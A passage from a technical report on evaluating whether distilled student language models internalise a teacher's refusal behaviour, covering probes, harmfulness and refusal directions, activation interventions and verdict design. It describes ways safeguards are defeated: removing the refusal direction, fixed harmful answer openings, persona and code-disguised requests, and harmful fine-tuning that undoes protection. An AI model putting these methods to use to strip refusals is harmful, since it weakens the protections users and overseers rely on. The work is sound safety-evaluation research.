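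Suppose training on ten refusals of fraud requests brings both the distilled student and the template control back to refusing 90% of such requests. The student then refuses 84% of requests involving other harms and 8% of harmless questions about fraud, while the control refuses 51% and 44%. Both models needed the same number of examples, so that count doesn't distinguish them. The student's recovery extends to other harms, and it refuses few harmless questions. This is much better evidence than the example count that its refusals depend on whether a request is harmful.

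The number of safety examples a model needs depends on which kind are used. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples mixed with different kinds of safety examples: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests. With 50 examples of each kind, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm most. The researchers then tested whether spreading these refusals evenly across categories of harm would help further.

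With no safety examples, the model's average harm score was 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding 150 random safety examples lowered it to 1.48, and adding 150 refusals spread across categories lowered it to 1.19. With 1,000 examples the scores were nearly equal, at 0.57 and 0.53, so careful selection mattered most when examples were scarce. Over-refusal rose with the number of examples. The main model appears to be a pretrained base, in which case these results are more about installing refusals than preserving them. But selected refusals also did better than random examples in two chat models that already had safety training, Llama 3 Instruct and Qwen2.5 Instruct.

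Pham and colleagues mixed 50 safety examples into ordinary training data and found that they barely helped. Guo and colleagues restored refusals completely by training on 50 safety examples after the ordinary training. The studies used different models and measures, but the order of training probably explains much of the gap, because the last examples a model trains on can override earlier ones. A recovery test should therefore use the same safety examples for every model and add them only after the ordinary training.

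## Testing whether the student represents harmfulness internally

A model can recognise harm and still comply, as happened in Kwon's prefilling experiments, so its answers can't establish whether it recognises harm. A tester who has the student's parameters can examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Testers can fairly easily find a signal there that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but it is much harder to determine whether the signal came from the teacher and whether the student's refusals depend on it.

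### Building a harmfulness direction

The tester runs the student on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the activation h at one layer and one token of each request, and averages each set. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The score of a new request x is then s(x) = h(x) · v. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two. If harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones (0, −3), dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A request with activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, which is close to the average score of 2.6 for harmful requests and far from the average of −2.4 for harmless ones.

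The tester needs separate requests for fitting the direction, choosing the layer and measuring the result. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fitted directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chose the layer with 50 more of each, and included requests from three new sources in the final test. Across 12 small models, the mean difference reached an average AUROC of 0.975. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A more elaborate fitting method raised the average only to 0.982, but with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, it caught 79.7% of harmful ones, compared with 70.6% for the mean difference. Testers should report both measures, because methods with similar AUROCs near 1 can still differ in how many harmful requests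 they catch at such a cut-off.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) used the same arithmetic to compute a refusal direction at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat-template tokens that follow the user's instruction. To check it, they removed the direction from chat models' activations, which stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and added it, which made them refuse harmless ones.

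The choice of labels matters as much as the choice of token. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts a model refused with prompts it did not. If a student refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, the two sets of labels are identical, and the tester cannot use them to separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. The tester also needs harmful requests that the student fulfils and harmless ones that it refuses. The two mixed cells of the two-by-two test are a good source of these.

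### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues used such mismatched requests to study chat models including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (July 2025). They had noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often without the template tokens after the instruction, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens. They located one cluster of activations for harmful requests that a model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which cluster the mismatched requests were closer to.

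At the last token of the instruction, activations followed whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model accepted had activations closer to those of refused harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused had activations closer to those of accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, activations instead followed the model's decision to accept or refuse. Of the positions that Zhao and colleagues examined, only the last token of the instruction grouped both kinds of misjudged request by harmfulness in every model.

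The researchers raise an objection to the second half of this evidence. A model may accept a harmful request because it misjudges the harm, in which case activations at the end of the prompt could still reflect the model's own judgement of harm. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, did not immediately resolve this, because adding either the harmfulness or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests.

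To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues used a reply-inversion task. In the prompt, they described what the user wanted, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer to a harmful request was therefore a word of agreement. The table shows the typical answers from their slides.

| Request | Change to the activations | Answer before | Answer after |
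|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No | No |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Add the refusal direction | Certainly | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals of ordinary requests but "Certainly" in the inverted task. A direction that only made refusal words more likely could not have produced both results. Adding the refusal direction led to "No" in both cases, even where "No" meant that a harmful request was harmless. This is good causal evidence that the two directions have different effects. Their cosine similarity is also low, at about 0.1 in Llama 2.

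A reader of the researchers' online summary questioned what "refusal" meant in this experiment. The published refusal rate for the inverted task was the rate of answering "No". The reader argued that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a real refusal. The researchers replied that the name describes the direction's effect of eliciting words that express refusal in a given context. They left open whether models represent the idea of declining or only the words for it. The dispute matters for distilled students because a strong refusal direction may reflect only a tendency to begin a stock sentence.

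Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by which cluster its activation at the end of the instruction is closer to. They report that it was 75% accurate on persuasive requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 did better in Llorente-Saguer's comparison, with an AUROC of 0.994 against 0.959. That comparison used different models and no disguised requests, so an internal signal may be most useful when disguised requests mislead a classifier that uses only the text.

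When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal barely changed, and the models' activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues lacked this kind of measurement when they claimed that recognition survives when refusals disappear, although they used ordinary training data. A student can therefore lose its guardrail and still pass a harmfulness test based on activations.

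### Training the two directions to work together

If a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it, a developer might try to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Requests that gave the model a persona had a strong harmfulness signal and a weak refusal signal. Requests disguised as code had little of either. The model also complied with requests that another model had reworded, which had a weak harmfulness signal and a strong refusal signal, so a strong refusal signal at the end of the prompt does not guarantee a refusal.

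The researchers also read activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The harmfulness signal in these activations was strong for both the persona and the reworded requests, even though the reworded ones had produced almost no signal in the prompt. It was weaker for code disguises. This shows that the model's activations reflect harmful text as the model writes it, but not that the model had recognised the request as harmful earlier.

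HARC trains a model so that both signals are strong on harmful requests and absent on harmless ones. For a harmful request, the central part of the loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

Here p_harm and p_refusal are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, and m is a target level. On a harmful request, the loss reaches zero once both similarities are at least m. On a harmless request, any positive similarity adds to the loss. The same terms apply within the answer. Two further terms train the model to write refusals of harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence.

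The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests and refusals. The first column of results averages over four kinds of attack, including the code disguise.

| Model and training | Attack success, average | Attack success, code disguise | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, released | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
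| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, released | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals reduced average attack success but more than doubled over-refusal, which a memorised refusal template could cause. HARC reduced both. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the two directions, because ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the KL term, which could itself limit over-refusal.

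The loss raises both signals on requests labelled harmful but does not require one to cause the other, so a model could learn two separate responses to the same examples. The loss also amplifies an existing signal, which is why, according to Chua and colleagues, requests disguised as code remained the hardest to stop. About 160 harmful training examples were enough to undo the protection.

If a student was trained this way, a probe based on the same directions will probably give good results because the training aimed at those scores. Rewording tests and interventions on the activations are more informative for such a student.

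### How a probe can score well without reading harm

How well a probe works depends on the contrast between the harmful and harmless requests in its training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to the activations of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets. The paper reports drops of 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets, but its detailed results show drops of 4 to 21 points on a new harmless dataset and 56 to 99 points on two new harmful ones. The probes labelled most unfamiliar requests harmless, whether or not they were harmful.

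Several checks showed that the probes had relied heavily on sentence form. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, and usually above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where a model has done very little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these requests and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe requests, which suggests that they relied on alarming words too.

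These results do not show that the models fail to recognise harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly on each of four datasets. The data used to fit the probe contrasted harmful requests with general instructions, which are written differently, so a probe could separate them without detecting harm.

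Punctuation alone can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Every harmful AdvBench request in Llorente-Saguer's data ended with a punctuation mark, compared with 0.1% of the harmless Alpaca requests. A classifier using only this difference had an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation before fitting anything. Activations also contain many other clues to a prompt's source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from raw activations with 86% to 89% accuracy.

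The October 2026 follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), reports more favourable results. It used 13 datasets and three open models, leaving one dataset out of the training each time. AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 on the nine datasets with harmful or malicious prompts. More varied training data probably explains part of the improvement over Wang and colleagues' results. The choice of measure also matters, because AUROC depends only on ranking. A probe that scores all unfamiliar requests too low can misclassify nearly all the harmful ones and still have a high AUROC if it scores them above the harmless ones.

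A probe that ranks prompts well by harmfulness can still be an unreliable detector. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the Llama probe detected 78% of harmful prompts in one unseen dataset but only 5% in another.

David and Fomin also tested whether a short instruction after the user's prompt, telling the model to classify it, makes activations easier for a probe to read. The instruction raised AUROC by an average of 0.038 for Llama, 0.032 for Gemma and 0.006 for Qwen. The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", although the real labels caught more harmful prompts at the strict cut-off in Llama and Gemma. Because an instruction that doesn't mention harm produced most of the AUROC gain, David and Fomin do not claim that the probe reads harmfulness itself. A tester who adds such an instruction is measuring a student that has been told to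 classify, so the result without the instruction is worth reporting too.

### Matched wording, control labels and new sources

The harmful and harmless requests used to fit a probe should match in sentence form, length and topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes test pairs that share a topic and a similar request frame but ask for different actions. People reviewed every pair a language model proposed. A tester can also fit the probe on pairs like these, keeping both requests in a pair on the same side of any data split. The two-by-two test then shows whether the probe's score changes more with harm or with alarming words.

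*The Entanglement Wall* also checks the pairs by keeping all the probe scores but reassigning the harmless partners at random within each category of request. If the harmful request scored higher than its true partner in 70% of pairs but higher than a random partner in 95%, much of the probe's apparent success would depend on differences between topics.

Control labels test how well a probe can score when the labels are unrelated to harmfulness. The tester gives each seed and all its variants the same arbitrary label, then fits a new probe to the same activations. On new seeds, this probe should score about 0.5. A much higher score suggests that variants of the same seeds are in both the training and test sets. A probe fitted to word counts and another fitted to first-layer activations are useful baselines. If they score 0.95 on the test requests, a score of 0.97 from a later layer is weak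 evidence that the student represents anything beyond wording.

Both harmful and harmless test requests should come from sources not used to fit the probe or choose the layer. The test should also cover several categories of harm, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do. A direction fitted only to fraud requests might miss weapons requests even if the student recognises both as harmful.

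The tester should fit a new direction for each model. In three of the four model families that Llorente-Saguer studied, a direction from the pretrained base worked almost as well in the chat version. In Gemma-3 the direction had rotated by 73 degrees. At a 1% false-positive rate, the base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful requests in the chat version, compared with 75.1% for the chat version's own direction. Applying the starting model's direction to a distilled student could therefore make it look as if the student had stopped recognising harm. (Even distillation on harmless answers may move these directions, which matters for the combined verdict.)

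### Why a high score may owe nothing to the teacher

Suppose a probe passes all these controls, and the same procedure scores 0.97 on the student both before and after distillation. The student could therefore distinguish harmful requests before it saw any of the teacher's refusals, so the score is no evidence that the refusals taught it to do so.

This is the result to expect in practice. Llorente-Saguer's probes had an average AUROC of 0.982 across pretrained bases, chat models and chat models whose refusal direction others had removed. Within each model family, average AUROC differed by at most 0.013 between these versions, and removing the refusal direction changed it by no more than 0.003. Wang and colleagues found similar results for base and chat models, including similar failures on new data. Pretraining text contains a lot about what people consider dangerous or wrong, so it is unsurprising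 that a base model's activations reflect it.

An increase after distillation would be more interesting, but it would not identify the cause. If the score rose from 0.88 to 0.97, the improvement might come from the harmless answers in the distillation data or from more practice with the chat template. If the student distilled without refusals also reaches 0.97, the refusals were unnecessary for the gain.

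*DANGERLENS* (2026) uses a similar design to identify which stage of training produced the signal a probe detects. It compares two models whose final training used the same safety data but whose earlier training data differed. It tests the probe on both models using the same requests, which reduces the noise from some requests being harder to classify. It treats each separate training run as one observation.

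### Changing the signal to see whether refusals change

The student can usually recognise harmful requests before distillation, so a more useful question is whether distillation made its refusals depend on that recognition. Testing this requires changing the harmfulness signal in the student's activations and measuring its refusals. A probe isn't enough, because activations can contain information that doesn't affect the model's output.

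There are two basic interventions on an activation h, using a direction v of length 1:

adding: h′ = h + αv

removing: h′ = h − (h · v)v

α sets the strength of the change. In the earlier two-number example, removing v = (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose score is zero. If the student uses the harmfulness signal, removing it should reduce refusals of harmful requests, and adding it should make the student refuse harmless ones.

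The table continues the invented example with new seeds. All three models have a probe score of 0.97. As a control, the tester also removes a random direction, changing each activation by the same amount.

| Share of harmful requests refused | No change | Random direction removed | Harmfulness direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 58% | 57% | 31% |
| Distilled student | 85% | 84% | 38% |
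| Template control | 60% | 59% | 52% |

Compared with the random change, removing the harmfulness direction lowers the refusal rate by 46 points in the distilled student, 26 in the starting model and 7 in the template control. Distillation therefore increased the refusals that depend on this signal by 20 points. With 100 independent requests, the 95% margin of error on that increase is about 13 points, treating the two drops as independent. The template control still has the signal, but most of its refusals no longer depend on it.

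The tester should also check that the models remain coherent and can still answer harmless questions after the change. Very large values of α can push activations far outside their normal range, so it is better to try several values. With matched pairs, the tester can find a realistic value by choosing the α that gives the harmless request the same harmfulness score as its harmful partner.

The reply-inversion task is a good second test. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request should make the student refuse the request when asked directly, and answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request could cause harm. If the student refuses but still answers "No", the direction probably represents a tendency to refuse rather than a judgement about harm. The test only works if the student can do the task without any intervention, and a small model may not be able to.

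An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. Llorente-Saguer compared a direction read at the last token of the prompt with one that combined the tokens of the whole request, and found that the two were about 73 degrees apart in the same layer. Removing the last-token direction cut AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 when the probe read that token, but by almost nothing when it read the whole request. A student could therefore keep refusing after a direction is removed because it still has the information elsewhere. Fitting new probes at several tokens and layers after the removal shows how much of the signal is left.

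Refusal also involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. Wollschläger et al. (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified several directions that affect refusal independently. They also showed that changing one direction can affect another even when the two are at right angles. A low cosine similarity between a student's harmfulness and refusal directions therefore does not show that its refusals do not depend on harmfulness. The tester can check for dependence by changing the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction and measuring how far the refusal signal moves at the end of the prompt.

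## Combining the results into a verdict

A student can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a verdict has to rest on the pattern of results. For example, a student may refuse reworded requests but continue a harmful answer, or comply despite a clear internal signal of harm. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, explains that a valid score should relate as expected to measures of both similar and distinct properties. A student with an internalised guardrail should therefore do well under rewording, translation and fixed openings, and rarely refuse harmless requests.

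### Starting with the cheapest tests

Some tests need only an interface for sending requests: rewording, the two-by-two test, new languages, multi-turn requests and, if the student shows its reasoning, the changed-fact test. The two-by-two test is a good place to start because a few hundred requests can expose a refusal template. If the student does badly, the developer may retrain it without running further tests.

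Results obtained through an interface need some care. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that safeguards around a deployed model can hide what the model itself would do. A refusal might therefore come from a separate filter. The paper also warns that limits on the number of requests can make results statistically weak. The provider may also change the model during testing. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 interfaces hourly for over four months and found, for example, nine likely changes across 14 interfaces at one provider. They detected these by comparing the probabilities for a single output token, a check that testers could repeat before each round. But only 23% of the interfaces they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities,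 and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

Many interfaces do not let users fix the start of an answer, which mainly limits tests of the teacher. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that none of its four main models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, supported this. A capable model may also notice that someone else wrote the opening. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted reasoning that contradicted models' stable preferences on harmless questions, such as their preferred kind of video game. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases. Recovery from a harmful opening may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to drop inserted text. Testing the student with openings that contradict its harmless preferences would show how strong that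 tendency is.

Testers who have the student's parameters can choose how its responses begin, change the chat template, fit probes and intervene on activations without training the student. Dose curves take more compute because they require many training runs. The template control and the student distilled without refusals also require the distillation data and the starting model. Without these comparison models, a tester can describe how the student refuses but usually can't tell whether it learned to do so from the teacher.

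### Fixing predictions and thresholds in advance

Running this many tests gives a tester many chances to find a favourable result. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a related danger, that evaluators may quietly relax a criterion after an inconvenient result. This is especially easy when the criterion is in ordinary language, such as "robust to rewording".

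The tester should write down the predictions, thresholds and analysis before collecting results. This plan needs to cover more than the main threshold. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) committed to its datasets, model settings, rules for reading and excluding answers, and outcome measures before the models for its main test existed. An outside timestamp makes such a record more credible.

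Thresholds should leave room for an unclear result. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) counted an estimate of at least 0.30 on one measure as a clear yes, a 95% upper limit below 0.10 as a clear no, and anything else as in between.

The plan should also state when a test is invalid, for example when the template control refuses as reliably as the teacher. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of what models retain during pretraining, marked a prediction as unscoreable if it failed a validity check, and never counted it as a pass or a failure. Guardrail tests need the same rule, because otherwise a student could get credit for passing tests that any model would pass.

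### Which verdict a pattern supports

To compare results across tests, a tester can calculate where the student falls between the template control and the teacher:

position = (student's rate − control's rate) / (teacher's rate − control's rate)

A position of 0 matches the control and 1 matches the teacher. The position can be calculated from refusal rates or harmful compliance rates. In the running hypothetical example, the student refused 85% of requests from new seeds, the control 60% and the teacher 97%, so the student's position is (85 − 60)/(97 − 60), or 0.68. When responses started with 20 fixed tokens of a harmful answer, the harmful compliance rate was 49% for the student, 68% for the control and 12% for the teacher, which gives a position of 0.34.

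Suppose the tester decided in advance to call a student closer to the teacher only if the whole 95% interval is above 0.5, and closer to the control only if the whole interval is below 0.5. With 100 independent requests per test, the intervals are about 0.46–0.89 for new seeds and 0.13–0.55 for fixed openings, so both results are undecided. With 400 requests per test, the intervals narrow to about 0.57–0.78 and 0.23–0.44, so the student counts as closer to the teacher on new requests and closer to the control once an answer has begun.

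Averaging the two positions would give 0.51 and hide this difference. A single benchmark score can also hide differences. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 models on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They found that separate scores for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text predicted individual results better than one overall score. The table below therefore keeps the tests separate.

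| Verdict | Pattern in the answers | Further training and internal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Template learning | Alarming words affect refusals more than harm does; results on new requests and fixed openings are close to the control's | Refusals fade about as fast as the control's; removing the harmfulness direction barely changes them |
| Recognition weakly tied to refusal | Harm matters more than wording, but the student often complies after a fixed opening or on repeated attempts | A well-controlled probe detects harm even in requests that the student fulfils |
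| Broadly internalised guardrail | Results are close to the teacher's on every test, with low over-refusal | Refusals outlast the control's; removing the harmfulness direction reduces them substantially |
| Guardrail that predates distillation | The starting model and the student distilled without refusals do about as well as the student | Internal interventions have similar effects before and after distillation |
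| Undecided | Tests conflict, margins are too wide or an essential comparison is missing | Results depend on the layer, the format or a single training run |

A student may receive two verdicts, because a guardrail that predates distillation can also be broad or only weakly tied to recognition. Rapid loss of refusals under further training is not enough by itself to decide the verdict. Neither is the presence of stock refusals in the training data, which Kim and Kim linked to over-refusal.

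The hypothetical student fits the second row of the table best. It refuses new requests far more often than the control, and the earlier intervention showed that its refusals depend on recognising harm. But that recognition often fails to stop an answer already under way. The student distilled without refusals refused far less often, so much of the guardrail came from the teacher.

### Testing the same students by behaviour, format and internal direction

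*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) applied three kinds of test to the same distilled students. The students started as released chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 2 or 3 billion parameters, and each learned from a larger model in its own family. They trained on 11,435 everyday instructions from Dolly with human-written answers. The training loss gave equal weight to matching these answers and matching the teacher's token probabilities.

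The researchers trained one version of each student with its usual chat template and another with plain headings for the instruction and response. They measured harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests, and on 1,600 HarmBench prompts covering 320 harmful behaviours. They also compared each student's refusal direction with the starting model's using cosine similarity, where 1 means the two directions are identical.

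The table gives harmful compliance in both test formats. Budathoki and colleagues measured similarity only with the chat template.

| Student | Similarity | SORRY-Bench, chat | SORRY-Bench, plain | HarmBench, chat | HarmBench, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before distillation | – | 16.04% | 19.92% | 11.56% | 17.75% |
| Gemma, chat training | 0.53 | 51.36% | 71.51% | 19.56% | 27.56% |
| Gemma, plain training | 0.99 | 19.18% | 40.99% | 14.25% | 34.81% |
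| Llama before distillation | – | 26.72% | 35.15% | 12.18% | 35.44% |
| Llama, chat training | 0.75 | 30.86% | 54.39% | 39.75% | 42.56% |
| Llama, plain training | 0.97 | 27.36% | 50.61% | 29.81% | 33.31% |
| Qwen before distillation | – | 36.29% | 44.92% | 17.69% | 33.94% |
| Qwen, chat training | 0.54 | 40.99% | 54.09% | 30.81% | 38.56% |
| Qwen, plain training | 0.99 | 34.93% | 57.65% | 17.81% | 38.44% |

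Gemma gives the clearest result in the usual chat format. Training with the chat template raised its harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench from 16.04% to 51.36% and turned its refusal direction well away from the original. Training on the same examples in the plain format raised compliance only to 19.18% and left the direction almost unchanged. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that refusals depend partly on the tokens that mark user and assistant turns, and that training on harmless answers after those tokens weakens this dependence.

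Plain training looks less protective in the cross-format results. In the plain format, the Gemma student fulfilled 40.99% of the SORRY-Bench requests, about twice the starting model's rate. Averaged over the three families and both benchmarks, plain training raised harmful compliance by 3.8 points in the chat format and 11.4 points in the plain format. Chat training raised it by 15.5 and 16.9 points. So plain training weakened refusals, but mostly in a format that a standard evaluation would not use.

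The plain-trained students may also have changed less in the chat format because they learned less there. Gemma's score for following ordinary instructions, measured by overlap with reference answers, rose from 22.35 to 30.18 after chat training but only to 23.63 after plain training. If plain training barely affected the student's behaviour in the chat format, a similarity of 0.99 in that format is unsurprising. Measuring the direction in the plain format would show whether it changed where refusals had weakened most.

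A tester should run both the student and its starting model with the full template, without the role labels and in the plain format. The starting model is an essential baseline because changing the format can weaken refusals even without distillation. Removing the role labels raised the original Qwen's harmful compliance on HarmBench from 17.69% to 48.75%, while the chat-trained student reached 45.75% in the same format.

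It is less clear what caused the damage. When the student used the chat template and the teacher saw the plain format, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench was 18.33%, compared with 51.36% when both used the template. But ordinary fine-tuning with the chat template and no teacher produced 53.18%, so distillation was evidently not necessary for the loss of refusals. The teacher's plain-format probabilities may have prevented a similar loss in the student, but the study did not test this.

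### When a preserved direction accompanies more harmful answers

The internal and behavioural tests gave conflicting results for the plain-trained Llama student. Its refusal direction stayed at 0.97 similarity to the original, but its harmful compliance on HarmBench rose from 12.18% to 29.81%. This could mean that the student still detected harm, but that detecting it led to refusal less reliably. Random variation in the requests is unlikely to explain the 17.6-point rise. Even if all five prompts for each behaviour always succeeded or failed together, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points.

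Other results suggest the rise may be specific to one run or one test format. On SORRY-Bench the same student's compliance rose by only 0.64 points, and on JailbreakBench it fell. HarmBench mixes several kinds of request, so it could reveal a weakness that other benchmarks miss. But when the researchers removed only the markers for the beginning of the text and the end of a turn, the student's HarmBench rate was 17.50%, close to the starting model's 16.38% in that format.

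Small changes to training also removed the effect. Llama students trained in the plain format had HarmBench rates of 12.56% with reverse KL divergence, 12.50% with both directions combined, and 11.44% when the teacher used the chat template. All three are close to the original 12.18%. The study reports no spread across training runs, so repeating the original training with several random seeds would show whether 29.81% is typical. Such variation can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on Dolly five times with the same settings. After the fourth pass through the data, harmful compliance ranged from 73% to 82% across the runs, though some of that spread came from random sampling of the answers.

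Still, a preserved direction is generally weak evidence that refusals are preserved. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared 20 public fine-tuned models with the chat models of the same families. One programming model's direction had a similarity of 0.97 to the original's, but its safety score fell by 13.45 points. Another model, trained to use software tools, had a similarity of only 0.71, but its safety score was 18.47 points higher than the original's. Across all 20 models, similarity was at most weakly related to the overall loss of safety and ability. For several models, choosing another layer or set of tokens changed the similarity by about 0.5, nearly as much as chat training changed Gemma's.

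Budathoki and colleagues computed their directions by contrasting harmful SORRY-Bench requests with harmless requests from Dolly, the dataset used to train the students. This is another problem because chat training could have rotated the direction by changing how the students represented Dolly requests, even if their representation of harm stayed the same. Recomputing the directions with harmless requests from another source would test this.

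Interventions provide somewhat better evidence. On 40 harmful requests, removing the refusal direction from the chat-trained Gemma raised harmful compliance from 25% to 62.5%, so many of its refusals still depended on that direction. The same change lowered the chat-trained Llama's compliance from 35% to 20%, but only because it damaged the answers. Nine of the 40 were repetitive or irrelevant, compared with one before. Adding the original direction to the plain-trained students reduced harmful compliance in all three families, but the researchers did not measure whether it also made the students refuse harmless requests.

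### What these students can and cannot show

The students could not have learned a refusal template from this training, because the data contained only ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The refusals that survived almost certainly came from the students' earlier safety training. The results for the plain-trained Gemma support a guardrail that predates distillation and largely survived in the chat format, but not one that was broadly internalised, because the model's refusals weakened substantially in the plain format and the study did not test over-refusal, other languages or fixed openings.

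The chat-trained Gemma clearly lost much of an existing guardrail, but it is unclear whether it became worse at detecting harm or whether detecting harm became less likely to trigger a refusal. The distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests (the study's "projection gap") fell from 368.78 to 175.60. This distance does not show how much the activations for individual requests overlap, so the student may still distinguish harmful requests reliably. A probe tested on new requests would provide better evidence.

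The models also can't be ranked by their projection gaps. Llama's original gap of 20.38 was far below Gemma's, but the two aren't directly comparable because activation scales differ between models. Llama's gap fell by only 9% after chat training, even though its harmful compliance on HarmBench rose more than the other two students' did.

The verdict for the plain-trained Llama is undecided. The HarmBench result is consistent with a student that recognises harmful requests but only weakly ties that recognition to refusal. The tester would need repeated training runs and a probe on the requests the student fulfilled to support that conclusion.

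All the students were trained with LoRA. Updating all the parameters might do more damage, as it did after 100 examples in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Some of the figures for ordinary fine-tuning are unreliable. The study lists Llama's compliance on AdvBench as 2.98 before such training, and as 0.0096 and 0.04 after it. The first number is probably a percentage and the other two fractions, meaning 0.96% and 4%. For Gemma fine-tuned in the plain format, one table gives a SORRY-Bench rate of 28.71% and another 17.80%. These errors don't affect the main distillation results, but they make comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning less certain.

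### A reporting checklist

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that few used statistical tests and recommends publishing a checklist with an explanation for every skipped item. For a distilled student, the report should give:

- the exact versions of the student, starting model and teacher, and whether the training data contained refusals, reasoning or token probabilities;
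- the tester's level of access, and the reason for omitting any test or comparison model;
- the chat template, system instructions and sampling settings used in training and testing;
- the predictions and thresholds, the date the tester fixed them, and any later changes;
- harmful compliance, over-refusal and incoherent answers for every comparison model, with the judge's error rates;
- the number of seeds, requests and training runs, with margins of error and the worst run;
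- the layer, token, format and requests used for each internal direction, and the effect of changing it;
- every conflicting or unscoreable result;
- the verdict, the harms, languages and formats it covers, and the changes that would require a new test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. For a student model, further training or a new chat template should trigger a retest.
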